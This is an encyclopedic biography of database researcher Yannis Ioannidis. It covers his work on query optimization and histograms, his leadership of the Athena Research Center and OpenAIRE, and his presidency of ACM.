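# Yannis Ioannidis: database researcher, head of the Athena Research Center and ACM president

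## Education, university posts and honours

Yannis Ioannidis (Γιάννης Ιωαννίδης) is a Greek computer scientist known for research on query optimization, which is how a database system finds an efficient way to answer a question. He taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and then at the University of Athens. From 2011 to 2021 he ran the Athena Research Center, a Greek public research centre for information technology, and from July 2022 to June 2026 he was president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM is an international society of computing researchers and professionals, and Athena RC's *Prof. Yannis Ioannidis* (2025) describes it as the largest of its kind in the world. It is based in New York, publishes journals and organises conferences, many of them through special interest groups. One such group, SIGMOD, covers data management and runs a leading database conference.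 Ioannidis joined ACM in 1983 as a student.

### From Istanbul to Berkeley

Ioannidis was born in Istanbul and lived there for his first five years. He recalled in eKathimerini's *Cooperation is the 'magical key' for progress* that the Turkish authorities arrested his father on false charges in 1964 and deported him. His mother sold the family's possessions for almost nothing and followed to Greece with Yannis and his infant sister.

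He studied electrical engineering at the National Technical University of Athens and received his diploma in July 1982. His diploma thesis was on recognising Greek phonemes by clustering, or grouping similar sounds. *ΓΙΑΝΝΗΣ Ε. ΙΩΑΝΝΙΔΗΣ*, the University of Athens' full Greek version of his curriculum vitae, also lists the technical university's prize for its best student that year. He went to the United States on a Harvard scholarship and completed a master's degree in applied mathematics in June 1983. Timos Sellis, a friend from Athens, also went to Harvard and then, like Ioannidis, to the University of California, Berkeley.

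At Berkeley, Ioannidis was a research assistant in the group behind Ingres, one of the earliest relational database systems. Eugene Wong supervised his doctorate, which he finished in July 1986. Ioannidis told eKathimerini that Wong taught him that "innovation outweighs erudition", meaning that he should listen to everyone and then be ready to throw out everything he had heard in favour of an idea of his own.

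### Relational databases and query plans

A relational database stores data in tables, which users search and combine with queries. A join combines two tables by matching rows that hold the same value in a chosen column. In *Towards an Algebraic Theory of Recursion*, Ioannidis and Wong (1991) built the join from simpler operations that form every possible pair of rows, keep the pairs whose values match, and drop the duplicate column. A sensible system avoids forming every pair if it can, and there are several ways to do this, some far more efficient than others.

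The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a university has one table with 20,000 students and another with 100,000 course enrolments, and someone wants the names of the 150 students on one course. The system could join the two tables in full, producing 100,000 rows, and then discard all but 150. Or it could find the 150 enrolments first and look up only those students. Each sequence of steps is called a query plan. Both plans give the same answer, but the second takes much less work. With two tables, a person can see which plan is better, but ten tables can be joined in about 3.6 million orders, before counting the different ways to carry out each join.

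A database system's query optimizer searches for an efficient plan. Patricia Selinger of IBM invented the approach that nearly all relational database vendors adopted, according to the IT History Society's *Patricia G. Selinger*. In this cost-based approach, the optimizer predicts how much work each candidate plan would take and picks the one that would take the least. Those predictions rest on size estimates, which are estimates of how many rows each step will produce. In the university example, the second plan is attractive only if the optimizer has some basis for estimating 150 enrolments on the course rather than 50,000.

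Ioannidis and Wong divided an optimizer's work into three stages. The optimizer first rewrites the query as other queries with the same answer. It then considers the orders in which the necessary actions could run, and finally fills in physical details, such as which indexes to use and when to remove duplicate rows. They presented this division as an abstraction, since the boundaries are less clear in real systems.

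### The thesis on recursive queries

Ioannidis's doctoral thesis, *Processing Recursion in Database Systems*, dealt with queries that no fixed number of joins can answer. For example, a table of fathers and sons might list Uranus as the father of Cronus, Cronus as the father of Zeus, and Zeus as the father of Ares. Joining this table with itself once gives grandfathers and grandsons, and another join gives great-grandfathers. But a query for all the descendants of Uranus has no limit on the number of generations, and the person writing it may not know how many the table contains.

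A recursive query gets round this with a definition that refers to itself. A father is an ancestor of his son, and the father of a person's ancestor is also that person's ancestor. The system applies the second rule repeatedly until it finds no new ancestors.

In *On the Computation of the Transitive Closure of Relational Operators* (1986), Ioannidis compared three ways for a database system to find all of a person's descendants, using Uranus as the example. In the "naive" method, the system in each round looks up the children of everyone it has found so far, so it finds the same people many times. In the "semi-naive" method, it looks up only the children of the people found in the last round, but still needs about as many rounds as there are generations. Ioannidis added a "smart" method, which Patrick Valduriez and Haran Boral proposed independently. Here the system also computes tables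 that jump two generations at once, then four, then eight, so the search reaches twice as far with each round. For a line of 1,000 generations, this takes roughly 20 joins, compared with about 1,000 for the semi-naive method.

The smart method uses fewer joins, but each handles larger tables, so it does not always do less work. Ioannidis therefore calculated how much data each method would move to and from disk on idealised family trees. When every father had one son, the smart method kept its advantage to a depth of about 2,000 generations. With two sons each, the semi-naive method first overtook it at 16 generations, when the table holds some 131,000 rows. With three sons each, this happened at eight generations. Ioannidis also simulated both methods on the commercial version of Ingres and concluded that the smart method was better in many but not all cases. It sometimes did worse partly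 because it may compute a long jump that the data do not need. This wastes the most work when the depth of the tree has just reached a power of two.

The longer paper with Wong put this work on an algebraic footing. Write *A* for one application of the recursive rule and *Q* for the rows the system starts with. The table it wants, *P*, is the smallest one that satisfies

*P* = *AP* ∪ *Q*,

where ∪ means putting the rows of two tables together. The solution is *P* = *A\*Q*, with

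*A\** = 1 + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

Applying *A\** to the starting rows gives those rows, plus what one application of the rule produces from them, plus what two applications produce, and so on. Ioannidis and Wong credited the underlying theorem to the logician Alfred Tarski. Their own contribution was to treat *A\** as an object in a closed semiring, an algebraic structure that has addition and multiplication but no subtraction. A researcher can then rearrange the expression for a query's answer much like a formula in school algebra, and each rearrangement suggests another way to compute the answer. The smart method, for instance, corresponds to the product … (1 + *A*⁴)(1 + *A*²)(1 + *A*), which gives every power of *A* exactly once when multiplied out.

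The paper acknowledges two limits of the theory. The theory excludes set difference, the operation that finds rows present in one table and missing from another, because that operation breaks the algebraic laws on which the rest depends. The paper also does not examine in detail when a rearranged query would run faster. Finding the fastest of many equivalent procedures is the central problem of query optimization, and Ioannidis worked on it for much of the following decade.

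### Wisconsin–Madison

Ioannidis became an assistant professor in the Computer Sciences Department at Wisconsin in the second half of 1986 and an associate professor in August 1993. In 1987 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding the continuation of his thesis work with a grant of $218,369. In 1991 it gave him a Presidential Young Investigator Award, which is for academics early in their careers. The award came with $312,500 over six years for "Database Support for Scientific Data", a different subject from his earlier work on recursion.

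By about 1996, database support for scientists had become one of Ioannidis's two main research areas, along with the optimization of complex queries, according to his Wisconsin home page, *Yannis E. Ioannidis*. For this work he was helping to build ZOO, a system meant to assist researchers through the whole life of an experiment, and he took his problems from projects on plant growth, DNA sequencing and microscopic imaging, among others.

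In these years he won at least as many prizes for teaching as for research. Students in the department chose him as professor of the year in 1987 and 1994, and the university gave him its Chancellor's award for distinguished teaching in 1996. When he left, the department named him a "Continuous Uddercator of Distinction (1987–1997)", presumably a joke about Wisconsin's dairy farms. Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, who joined the department in 2000, after Ioannidis had left, and is now dean of the university's computing college, told Robey, in *ACM president*, that everyone there knew of Ioannidis's "incredible dedication to the classroom". His comment is evidence of Ioannidis's lasting reputation, but not of what the classes were like.

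Ioannidis supervised seven completed doctoral theses at Wisconsin. Two are close to his own best-known work. Younkyung Kang's, in 1991, was on randomized algorithms for query optimization, and Viswanath Poosala's, in 1997, was on estimation with histograms, which are compact summaries of the values in a column. Renée Miller's thesis, completed in August 1994, supplied formal foundations for tools that merge or translate data between tables of different design, where users need to know whether information will be lost. She published on this question with Ioannidis and his Wisconsin colleague Raghu Ramakrishnan. By February 2011, Ioannidis had supervised four more doctorates at Athens, including Georgia Koutrika's on tailoring queries to a user's preferences.

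### The move to Athens

Ioannidis became an associate professor at the University of Athens in May 1997 without resigning from Wisconsin, according to Academia Europaea's profile *Yannis Ioannidis*. He spent his last year as an associate professor at Wisconsin on leave, became a full professor there in 1998, still on leave, and held that post until 1999. Accounts of his departure therefore differ. MaDgIK's *Yannis Ioannidis*, the biography on the site of his Athens research group, dates his Wisconsin years from 1986 to 1997, when he moved to Athens. Athena RC's *Yannis Ioannidis* describes him as "finally leaving in 1999", when his Wisconsin post ended.

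| Period | Wisconsin–Madison | University of Athens |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | Assistant professor | – |
| 1993–1997 | Associate professor | Associate professor from May 1997 |
| 1997–1998 | Associate professor, on leave | Associate professor |
| 1998–1999 | Full professor, on leave | Associate professor |
| 1999–2001 | – | Associate professor |
| From July 2001 | – | Full professor |

For about two years he held posts in both Madison and Athens, and for one of those years his rank was higher in Madison. His work in Wisconsin ended gradually: Minos Garofalakis and Chee-Yong Chan finished their doctorates there in 1998 and 1999, and Neoklis Polyzotis in 2003. Ioannidis himself speaks of 15 years abroad, four as a student and 11 as a teacher, which puts his return in 1997.

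Arpaci-Dusseau mistakenly recalled that Ioannidis had left for the National Technical University of Athens, where Ioannidis took his first degree. Every curriculum vitae lists the professorship at the University of Athens, a separate institution, in what is now its Department of Informatics and Telecommunications.

Ioannidis told eKathimerini that he went back to Greece because the things that cannot be measured are better there, though those that can be measured are usually better abroad.

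### Fellowships and other honours

ACM made Ioannidis a Fellow, its most senior grade of member, in 2004 "for contributions to database systems, particularly query optimization", according to the official citation reproduced by the University of Athens (2005). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the other large professional society in the field, made him a Fellow in 2010. Its citation, as given in the csauthors.net profile *Yannis E. Ioannidis*, is slightly broader: "for contributions to database systems including query optimization and data management".

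Two professional bodies, six years apart, singled out the same part of his work in their citations. Neither citation names a paper or result, or shows how much his work influenced any database in use today. Ioannidis or his employers supplied most of the information in his CVs, so the CVs are good sources for dates and titles but poor ones for the importance of his work.

Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy whose members elect new members, admitted him to its informatics section in 2011, without stating a reason on his profile. In 2006 Greece's president presented him with the Xanthopoulos–Pneumatikos award, a national prize for university teaching. He received SIGMOD's Contributions Award in 2017. According to MaDgIK, it was for "sustained leadership and dedicated service to the database community", so it recognised his work on committees and boards. He also received the "10-Year Best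 Paper Award" in 2003 for a 1993 paper on histograms.

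## Research on how databases plan queries

The research that ACM and the IEEE honoured concerns two weaknesses of cost-based optimizers. When a query joins many tables, there are too many plans to compare, and the comparison depends on size estimates that can be badly wrong. Ioannidis began working on how to search through the plans in 1987, mainly through experiments. In 1991 he turned to the size estimates, where his main results are theorems.

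### Too many plans

The 3.6 million join orders for ten tables (10! = 3,628,800) include only left-deep plans, in which every join adds one stored table to the result so far. A bushy plan can also join two intermediate results. Counting bushy plans raises the total to 18!/9!, or about 17.6 billion. An optimizer that evaluated a million plans a second would need almost five hours to evaluate them all. With 20 tables, it would need about 77,000 years for the left-deep plans alone.

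Optimizers avoid much of this work through dynamic programming. They find the most efficient way to join each small group of tables once, then reuse the answer in larger plans. The work still grows with the number of tables *n*, at a rate between *n*³ and 3ⁿ. Suciu (2026), in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, puts the practical limit at between 14 and 100 tables. Larger queries are rare, but Suciu cites one with 4,598 tables on SAP's HANA database and explains that such queries arise when people define views (stored queries that users treat as tables) on top of other views.

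In 1987 most systems handled queries of fewer than ten tables, and their optimizers could search almost every plan. Ioannidis and Eugene Wong, his former supervisor, expected this to change as databases began to serve expert systems and answer recursive queries like those in Ioannidis's thesis.

### Simulated annealing

In *Query Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (1987), Ioannidis and Wong applied to query planning a search method that chip designers already used to lay out circuits. Scott Kirkpatrick and two colleagues had proposed the method in 1983, by analogy with cooling a molten material slowly so that it forms a crystal. As far as Ioannidis and Wong knew, nobody had used a probabilistic algorithm for query optimization before.

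The method treats two plans as neighbours if one small change turns one into the other. It then works as follows:

1. The optimizer starts from any complete plan and a high "temperature" *T*, a number that controls how readily it accepts a worse plan.
2. It picks a neighbouring plan at random and calculates Δ*C*, the neighbour's cost minus the current plan's cost.
3. If the neighbour costs no more, the optimizer moves to it. If the neighbour costs more, the optimizer moves to it with probability exp(−Δ*C*/*T*).
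4. After a set number of tries, it lowers the temperature and goes back to step 2.
5. It stops when the temperature is very low and the cost no longer changes.

Suppose a neighbour has a cost 10 units higher than the current plan. At a temperature of 20, the optimizer accepts it about 61% of the time, but at a temperature of 2, it accepts it less than 1% of the time. Accepting worse plans early on helps the optimizer escape local minima, which are plans with a lower cost than all their neighbours but not the lowest overall. An optimizer that accepted only improvements would get stuck at the first local minimum it reached.

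Mathematicians had proved that annealing finds the optimal state if the temperature falls slowly enough. Ioannidis and Wong judged this too slow to be practical, so they lowered the temperature faster, in some runs multiplying it by 0.95 after each stage. Their method was therefore no longer guaranteed to find the optimal state.

Their experiments were few and very small. They looked for the lowest-cost way to compute an ancestor query on a father-and-son table one disk page long, and did not reorder joins between different tables. The search began from the semi-naive method, which had a cost of 12 when the query needed up to three applications of the recursive rule. In that case, annealing always found the best plan, which had a cost of 6 and was the "smart" method that Ioannidis had published the year before. With up to seven applications, annealing reduced the cost from 36 to 21, while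 the true minimum was 18.

Ioannidis and Wong called the results encouraging but too limited for general conclusions. They also found a flaw in their design. Many of the small changes, such as swapping the two sides of a union, did not affect the cost, so the search could run for a long time without making progress.

### Two-phase optimization

Ioannidis tested the idea on ordinary joins with his doctoral student Younkyung Kang. Their paper *Randomized Algorithms for Optimizing Large Join Queries* (1990) compared annealing with a simpler method called iterative improvement, which starts from a random plan and moves only to more efficient neighbouring plans until it can find no more. It then starts again from another random plan, and at the end it keeps the best plan found across all the runs.

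Iterative improvement found a good plan within a few descents and then made little progress. Annealing spent a long time among high-cost plans while the temperature was high, but usually ended with a better plan. Ioannidis and Kang combined the two methods in two-phase optimization, which makes ten quick descents, takes the best plan found, and starts annealing from it at a low temperature, initially a tenth of that plan's cost. The search can still climb out of shallow local minima but no longer spends time on very bad plans.

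Ioannidis and Kang tried all three methods on randomly generated queries of 5 to 100 joins, with twenty queries at each size up to 40 joins and five at each larger size. They ran each method five times per query and gave iterative improvement as much time as the others. They skipped annealing where a single run would have taken over two hours. For queries of 5 or 10 joins, the methods almost always found equally good plans. On larger queries, two-phase optimization generally did best, followed by annealing. It was also faster than annealing in every case, by up to a factor of four.

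A smaller set of tests added a third way of carrying out joins. On one group of 40-join queries, iterative improvement produced plans that cost on average 3.57 times as much as the cheapest plan found by any method, compared with 1.36 times for annealing and 1.29 times for two-phase optimization. Annealing thus accounted for most of the improvement in this case, while the two-phase method produced slightly better plans and ran much faster. Where the tables were all of similar size, the three methods' results were within about 1% of one another.

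To explain the results, Ioannidis and Kang sampled thousands of plans for each of 40 queries. They found that local minima typically had costs several orders of magnitude lower than random plans, and that many lay close together. They conjectured that the costs form a "cup" with a bumpy bottom. Iterative improvement keeps going back to the rim, while two-phase optimization drops to the bottom once or a few times and then explores it. *Left-Deep vs. Bushy Trees*, a later paper by the pair, described a similar "well" both for left-deep plans alone and for the larger space that includes bushy plans, though the two wells differed in quality.

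The ranking of the methods was not settled. Arun Swami and Anoop Gupta had concluded in 1988 that annealing was never better than iterative improvement, however much time it had. Their study considered only left-deep plans, measured processor time instead of disk transfers, and defined neighbouring plans differently. Ioannidis and Kang thought the definition of neighbours was the most likely reason for the conflicting results. Swami and Gupta's neighbouring plans differed more drastically from each other, which would make the cup-shaped cost surface much less smooth, but Ioannidis and Kang did not test this explanation.

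They also left a comparison with the established dynamic-programming optimizers for future work, and they never ran the winning plans on real data. The costs in these experiments were predictions based on the usual assumption that every value in a column is equally common. If that assumption is wrong, even a perfect search may choose a slow plan.

### How errors in size estimates grow

Database researchers already believed that errors in size estimates grow exponentially as a query joins more tables, but had largely ignored the problem because most queries were small. Ioannidis and Stavros Christodoulakis, of the Technical University of Crete, gave the belief a mathematical basis in *On the Propagation of Errors in the Size of Join Results* (1991).

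Take one value, such as a particular customer number, that appears in every table of a query. A query with *N* joins has *N* + 1 tables. Let *d*ⱼ be the relative error in the optimizer's count of that value in table *j*, meaning the true count minus the estimate, divided by the estimate. The error *D* in the number of result rows with that value then satisfies

1 + *D* = (1 + *d*₀)(1 + *d*₁) … (1 + *d*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

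Joining tables multiplies their row counts, so it also multiplies the errors in those counts. Suppose the optimizer has the right count for the first table but only half the true count for each of the six tables joined to it. Each join doubles the error, so the final estimate is too small by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. By the same formula, the error in each of the seven tables must stay below about 10% to keep the true count below twice the estimate after six joins.

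The proof covers queries that join tables on equal values, where each table uses only one column for joining and all those columns contain the same set of values. Even in these queries, errors can cancel if the optimizer's estimates are too high for some tables and too low for others. But Ioannidis and Christodoulakis pointed out that a value common in one table is often common in the rest. An optimizer that treats all values as equally frequent will then underestimate that value's frequency in each table.

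They also found a partial remedy. In their example, storing the exact count of only the most common value in every table greatly reduced the error. Beyond a certain number of joins, the error began to shrink, because the most common value made up more and more of the result as joins were added. Improving the statistics for only one table made no difference if the optimizer still assumed equal frequencies in the others.

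The paper is about the sizes of results, and a wrong estimate of size does not always lead to a bad plan. If the optimizer underestimates two competing plans by the same factor, it will still choose the better one. Ioannidis and Christodoulakis left open how errors affect the ranking of plans.

### Serial histograms

A histogram reduces these errors by dividing a column's values into buckets and storing an average frequency for each. Database systems usually group neighbouring values, such as ages 20 to 29. *Optimal Histograms for Limiting Worst-Case Error Propagation in the Size of Join Results* (Ioannidis and Christodoulakis, 1993) showed that this can be a poor choice for joins, and that grouping values that occur about equally often is better.

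They called a histogram serial if the frequencies in its buckets do not overlap: for any two buckets, every frequency in one is at least as high as every frequency in the other. For example, suppose a column has three values, which occur 90, 8 and 2 times. If the system joins the column with itself, each value produces the square of its frequency in rows, so the result has 90² + 8² + 2² = 8,168 rows. The optimizer's estimate depends on the buckets:

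| Buckets | Serial? | Estimated rows |
|---|---|---|
| {90, 8, 2} | Yes, trivially | 3,333 |
| {90, 2}, {8} | No | 4,296 |
| {90, 8}, {2} | Yes | 4,806 |
| {90}, {8, 2} | Yes | 8,150 |

Replacing frequencies with their average lowers the sum of their squares unless they are already equal, so the best histogram is the one with the highest estimate. The loss is small for 8 and 2, which are close together, and large for 90 and 2. A serial histogram can still give a poor estimate. For example, {90, 8}, {2} misses more than 40% of the rows.

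Ioannidis and Christodoulakis proved that, for a given number of buckets, some serial histogram is always optimal in the worst case, which occurs when values rank in the same order of frequency in every table. Their proof applied to queries in which each table uses the same column, or set of columns, for all its joins. It does not identify the best serial histogram in general, because that depends on the data and the number of joins. For very large queries, though, they proved that it is best to give the most common values buckets of their own and group all the other values together.

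Ioannidis (1993), in *Universality of Serial Histograms*, extended the result to queries whose tables join on different columns, as long as the joins form no loops. He also proved a matching result for the smallest possible query results, on the assumption that the columns of each table are independent. To show the size of the effect, he calculated the worst-case error for columns with 100 values, some moderately more common than others:

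| Histogram | 1 join | 5 joins | 10 joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bucket | 4.64% | 25.46% | 57.39% |
| Five buckets, not serial | 4.60% | 25.22% | 56.79% |
| Four most common values separate, the rest together | 2.15% | 11.22% | 23.70% |
| Five serial buckets of 20 values each | 1.10% | 5.62% | 11.56% |

The badly chosen five-bucket histogram stores five times as much information as the single bucket but is hardly any better. Between the extremes, serial histograms are not guaranteed to do better than a single bucket. Ioannidis noted that for some data, one with many buckets does worse.

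*Universality of Serial Histograms* appeared at the 1993 Very Large Data Bases (VLDB) conference. It is presumably the paper that earned Ioannidis his "10-Year Best Paper Award" in 2003, since MaDgIK lists the award as a VLDB prize.

### From theorems to working systems

These results were hard to use because finding the best worst-case histogram required information about the whole query that a system could get only by, in effect, running the query first. Ioannidis and Poosala (1995) removed this obstacle in *Balancing Histogram Optimality and Practicality for Query Result Size Estimation* by considering average performance instead of the worst case. They proved that if the system knows each table's frequencies but not how they line up across tables, the best histogram for a column is the one that works best when the table joins with itself. This histogram doesn't depend on the rest of the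 query, so a system can build it once and use it for every query.

Finding the best serial histogram still took exponential time. Ioannidis and Poosala recommended a simpler type, which keeps exact frequencies for a few of the most and least common values and one average for all the others. It was less accurate than the best serial histogram but much faster to build.

Another drawback of serial histograms is that the system has to store a list of the values in every bucket, because values with similar frequencies may be scattered across a column. This is especially awkward for range queries, such as a search for all salaries between two amounts. In *Improved Histograms for Selectivity Estimation of Range Predicates* (1996), Poosala and Ioannidis, with Peter Haas and Eugene Shekita, both of IBM, returned to buckets of neighbouring values but chose the boundaries more carefully.

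One of their designs, MaxDiff, puts the boundaries where the frequency changes most from one value to the next. Another, the compressed histogram, gives very common values their own buckets and divides the rest so that each bucket covers about the same number of rows. Both designs can also account for the gaps between values by multiplying each value's frequency by the distance to the next value.

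The group also improved the estimates within buckets by storing how many different values each bucket contained. Suppose a bucket covers the numbers 1 to 100 and contains 200 rows but only ten different values, and the optimizer needs to estimate how many rows have values from 10 to 25. Spacing the ten values evenly puts two of them in that range, which gives an estimate of 40 rows. Treating all 100 numbers as present gives 32. Some earlier histograms treated the bucket as if it contained only its lowest value, which gives zero.

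These histograms were quick to build. Building a compressed histogram from a sample of 2,000 of 100,000 rows took 5.9 milliseconds, and building a MaxDiff histogram took 7.0, not counting the time to draw the sample. An older type of histogram, built with an algorithm that processed every row, took about five seconds.

Histograms were already standard. Poosala and colleagues listed DB2, Informix, Ingres, Microsoft SQL Server and Sybase as products that used them. Some systems also kept exact counts of the most common values before Ioannidis and Christodoulakis published their theorems. The two learned this from Patricia Selinger in a personal communication in 1989. Their theorems explained when this existing practice works well. PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database system, now stores the most common values of a column separately and divides the others into buckets with roughly equal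 numbers of rows. This is very close to the compressed histogram, but the resemblance alone does not prove that PostgreSQL's developers took the design from the 1996 paper.

The evidence that products adopted his search methods is weaker. In about 2010, in a message titled *join ordering via Simulated Annealing*, the programmer Jan Urbański told other PostgreSQL developers about a rough prototype that chose join orders by simulated annealing. He hoped it could eventually replace PostgreSQL's genetic optimizer, another randomized method. The message shows that the idea still interested developers two decades later, but not that PostgreSQL adopted it.

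Researchers have since looked for better histograms and for other ways to deal with estimation errors. Some methods sample the data while planning a query, and others calculate an upper limit on the size of a result. *Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation* (2019) describes a method of the second kind, which divides each table into a few parts and stores the number of rows in each, along with the largest number of times any one value occurs. An optimizer that uses such limits may overestimate the size of a result, but it cannot make the repeated underestimates that Ioannidis and Christodoulakis warned about.

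### Later research

In Athens, Ioannidis's interests widened to include recommender systems and personalization, which adapt results to individual users, as well as large-scale data processing and digital storytelling. Much of this work began with problems from other fields, including the life sciences, the humanities and the arts. An earlier biography lists more than 160 articles, three patents and one start-up, which he co-founded to build on his group's research. MaDgIK's biography now lists over 180 articles, four patents and several new companies whose creation he has led or is leading. Neither biography names the companies or describes the patents, so these totals give little idea of how widely the later work is used.

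## Running the Athena Research Center and advising on research in Greece

Ioannidis was president and general director of the Athena Research Center from January 2011 to February 2021, while remaining a professor at the University of Athens. Greece had accepted its first international bailout eight months before he took over, so he ran the centre through most of the country's debt crisis.

### How Athena works

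Athena began in 2003 as IRIS ("Integrated Research for the Information Society") and took its current name in 2006. According to the centre's website, its purpose was to bring together and expand Greek research on information and communication technology. It started with three existing institutes, which worked on language and speech processing, cultural and educational technology, and industrial systems. The founding act also provided for new institutes and for smaller units to build expertise in new areas. By 2009 the centre also had an institute for information management, the field closest to Ioannidis's own. He was an adjunct researcher there before he became the centre's president.

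Athena's money comes partly from the Greek state and partly from project grants. The state money comes through the General Secretariat for Research and Innovation (GSRI), which supervises and funds 11 research centres, according to slides by GSRI (2023). Athena competes with other institutions for grants, especially in the European Commission's research programmes.

The general director manages the centre, but a board of directors has the power to make decisions and follow up on them. The Athena Research Center's management page describes the board under Ioannidis's successor, Ioannis Emiris, who chairs it. The other members include institute directors and representatives of the researchers and technical staff. The vice-president, Minos Garofalakis, finished his doctorate under Ioannidis at Wisconsin. If the board had similar powers in Ioannidis's time, he could not have made major decisions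 alone.

For a time he also had more direct control over one part of the centre, as acting director of the Institute for Language and Speech Processing, with Spyros Raptis as his deputy. The institute's director is responsible for both its finances and its scientific work.

### Athena's record from 2011 to 2021

Athena's list of institutes and units is the clearest evidence of how it changed. An older version of its website, apparently from Ioannidis's years in office, lists three institutes and five units. Athena also had three institutes in 2003, but the website's list includes only the information management institute and not the one for cultural and educational technology. Four of the units worked on space programmes, robot perception, environmental and networking technologies, and computing for pharmaceutical research. The fifth, Corallia, supports groups of technology companies and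 helps start-ups. GSRI now lists four institutes and seven units, so some of the expansion came after he left.

Athena Research Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists more than 900 members and 198 active projects in 2024. These numbers are a poor guide to Ioannidis's presidency because it had ended three years earlier and they include the work of Archimedes, an AI research unit that opened in 2022. Measuring growth during his presidency would require comparable counts of staff, projects and income from 2011 and 2021. Even then, some of the change would be due to state budgets, European grants and the researchers who won them.

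Athena RC credits Ioannidis with leading or jointly leading more than 100 research projects over his career, funded by governments and companies in the United States and Europe. He told eKathimerini that his team had 80 scientists from the University of Athens, Athena and international organisations, working on climate, health, open science and digital storytelling. The storytelling group has made more than 35 productions for museums, archaeological sites and public spaces in six countries. Visitors follow a story on a phone or tablet, come across the exhibits as it unfolds, and can change its course.

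### OpenAIRE and European research infrastructure

Ioannidis's most prominent European project was OpenAIRE, which helps people find research that is free to read and reuse. The European Commission requires researchers with its grants to make their papers openly available, but those papers are spread across thousands of university archives and journals. OpenAIRE gathers information about them in one place:

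1. Archives and journals publish a description of each item in a standard format, with details such as its title, authors and date.
2. OpenAIRE's software collects these descriptions and merges those that refer to the same work. If one author deposits a paper in Athens and another deposits it in Madison, a search should find one paper with two locations.
3. The software then links each paper to related items, such as the data behind it and the grant that paid for it.

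Readers can use the result to find free copies of papers, and funders can use it to see what their grants produced. The papers usually stay in the original archives. Researchers whose institutions have no archive can deposit papers and data in Zenodo, a free repository. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed Zenodo with OpenAIRE and runs it. OpenAIRE also has national desks that advise researchers on open access.

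Ioannidis coordinated four successive OpenAIRE projects and headed the legal entity behind the service, according to OpenAIRE's profile of him. He also chaired its executive board but no longer sits on it. eKathimerini calls him OpenAIRE's founder, but "coordinator" is more exact because OpenAIRE was a joint European project. Athena took part in this work while it employed him as president. It also jointly coordinated HELIX, a project to build a national data service for Greek researchers.

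Ioannidis supports open science, arguing that taxpayers fund most research and so should be able to see its results. "Science is not a business and cannot become one," he wrote on his OpenAIRE profile. He told eKathimerini that far fewer studies can be reproduced than one would hope, and that researchers should publish every stage of publicly funded work so that others can check it. OpenAIRE makes such checks easier by linking papers to their data.

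He also coordinated EOSC Future, a project to build the core of the European Open Science Cloud, through which researchers are meant to share data and computing services across borders. He was software director in the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. One aim of his team's medical work is to combine patient data from several hospitals without breaching privacy. This matters most for rare diseases, because a single hospital may have too few patients for a statistically reliable result.

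From 2012 to 2023 Ioannidis was Greece's delegate to the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures (ESFRI), where governments plan shared facilities such as laboratories, telescopes and data services. He sat on its executive board from 2016 to 2022, was a vice-chair from 2019 to 2021, and remains a permanent expert. For about nine of his years as delegate, he also ran the Athena Research Center, which built research infrastructure itself.

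He has also been Greece's delegate to the steering board of the European Open Science Cloud. Athena RC says he has served as a scientific adviser or evaluator for Greek bodies including the National Science and Technology Council and the Ministry of Health. It gives no dates or duties for either role, so his influence on Greek policy is hard to judge from this.

### Archimedes

Archimedes, Athena's unit for research on AI, data science and algorithms, opened in January 2022, 11 months after Ioannidis stepped down. The "Greece 2021" Committee, which organised the bicentenary of the Greek War of Independence, had forwarded a proposal for the unit to the European Union's pandemic recovery fund, which approved €21 million. Athena Research Center's *ARCHIMEDES Unit* states that EU money was to cover the first four years.

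The unit pays for doctoral students and visiting researchers, runs training programmes, and works with universities in Greece and abroad. Its research ranges from the mathematics of machine learning and game theory to practical uses of AI. It has produced more than 300 publications in leading conferences and journals, according to Athena Research Center's *NEWSLETTER // 22 // The Season Begins*. In 2024 it helped organise a national AI competition for secondary-school students, who could go on to represent Greece at an international olympiad.

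Ioannidis's role in Archimedes is unclear. His profile on the unit's website gives his affiliations as the University of Athens and ACM and mentions no post in the unit. When Archimedes was founded, the Hellenic Artificial Intelligence Society's *ARCHIMEDES* named three other people as its managers: Timos Sellis, Christos Papadimitriou and Constantinos Daskalakis. Sellis, the head of the unit, is the friend who went with Ioannidis from Athens to Harvard and Berkeley. Emiris was already president of Athena when the committee announced the funding.

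### The prime minister's AI committee

Sellis and Daskalakis also joined the High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis set up in late 2023 to help prepare a national AI strategy. Ioannidis was not a member. Mitsotakis's decision, in the Government Gazette of 17 January 2024, names 11 people, with Daskalakis as chair.

Ioannidis is also not credited in the committee's report, *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which thanks some 30 contributors besides the committee's members. The committee could invite outside experts to its meetings, and it interviewed more than ten researchers and others in education, whom it did not name. It may therefore have consulted him, though the blueprint is not his work.

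The members, who were unpaid, presented their proposals to Mitsotakis on 25 November 2024, as Protothema's *Six flagship projects for Artificial Intelligence in Greece* (2024) reported. They considered Greece a latecomer to AI that should concentrate on a few areas where it had an advantage or a pressing need, such as shipping, culture and climate. In their survey of 21 AI start-ups with Greek connections, respondents gave Greece an average score of 2.5 for skilled staff, compared with 3.7 internationally. Greece scored below 2 on all six other factors, including funding and computing power.

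The committee recommended six "flagship" programmes:

| Programme | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Data and AI strategy | Government units to catalogue public-sector data and coordinate AI policy; supervised trials of new AI products |
| Research and education institute | A graduate school and research centre with its own legislation and endowment |
| Online education platform | Courses by academic and industry experts, paid according to use; AI competitions |
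| Support for AI companies | A bid for a European "AI Factory", offering start-ups subsidised computing and shared data |
| Greek language and culture | A collection of high-quality Greek material, with suitable licences, for training AI models |
| Ethics and democracy | A global forum on AI ethics in Greece; an observatory to track AI's effects on democracy worldwide |

The fourth programme has produced the most visible results. Greece won its bid for an AI Factory, called Pharos, which is to help companies and researchers use AI in health, sustainability, and Greek language and culture. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* puts its budget at €30 million. According to Athena Research Center's *Annual Activity Reports*, Pharos is one of the centre's flagship initiatives and entered its implementation phase in 2025.

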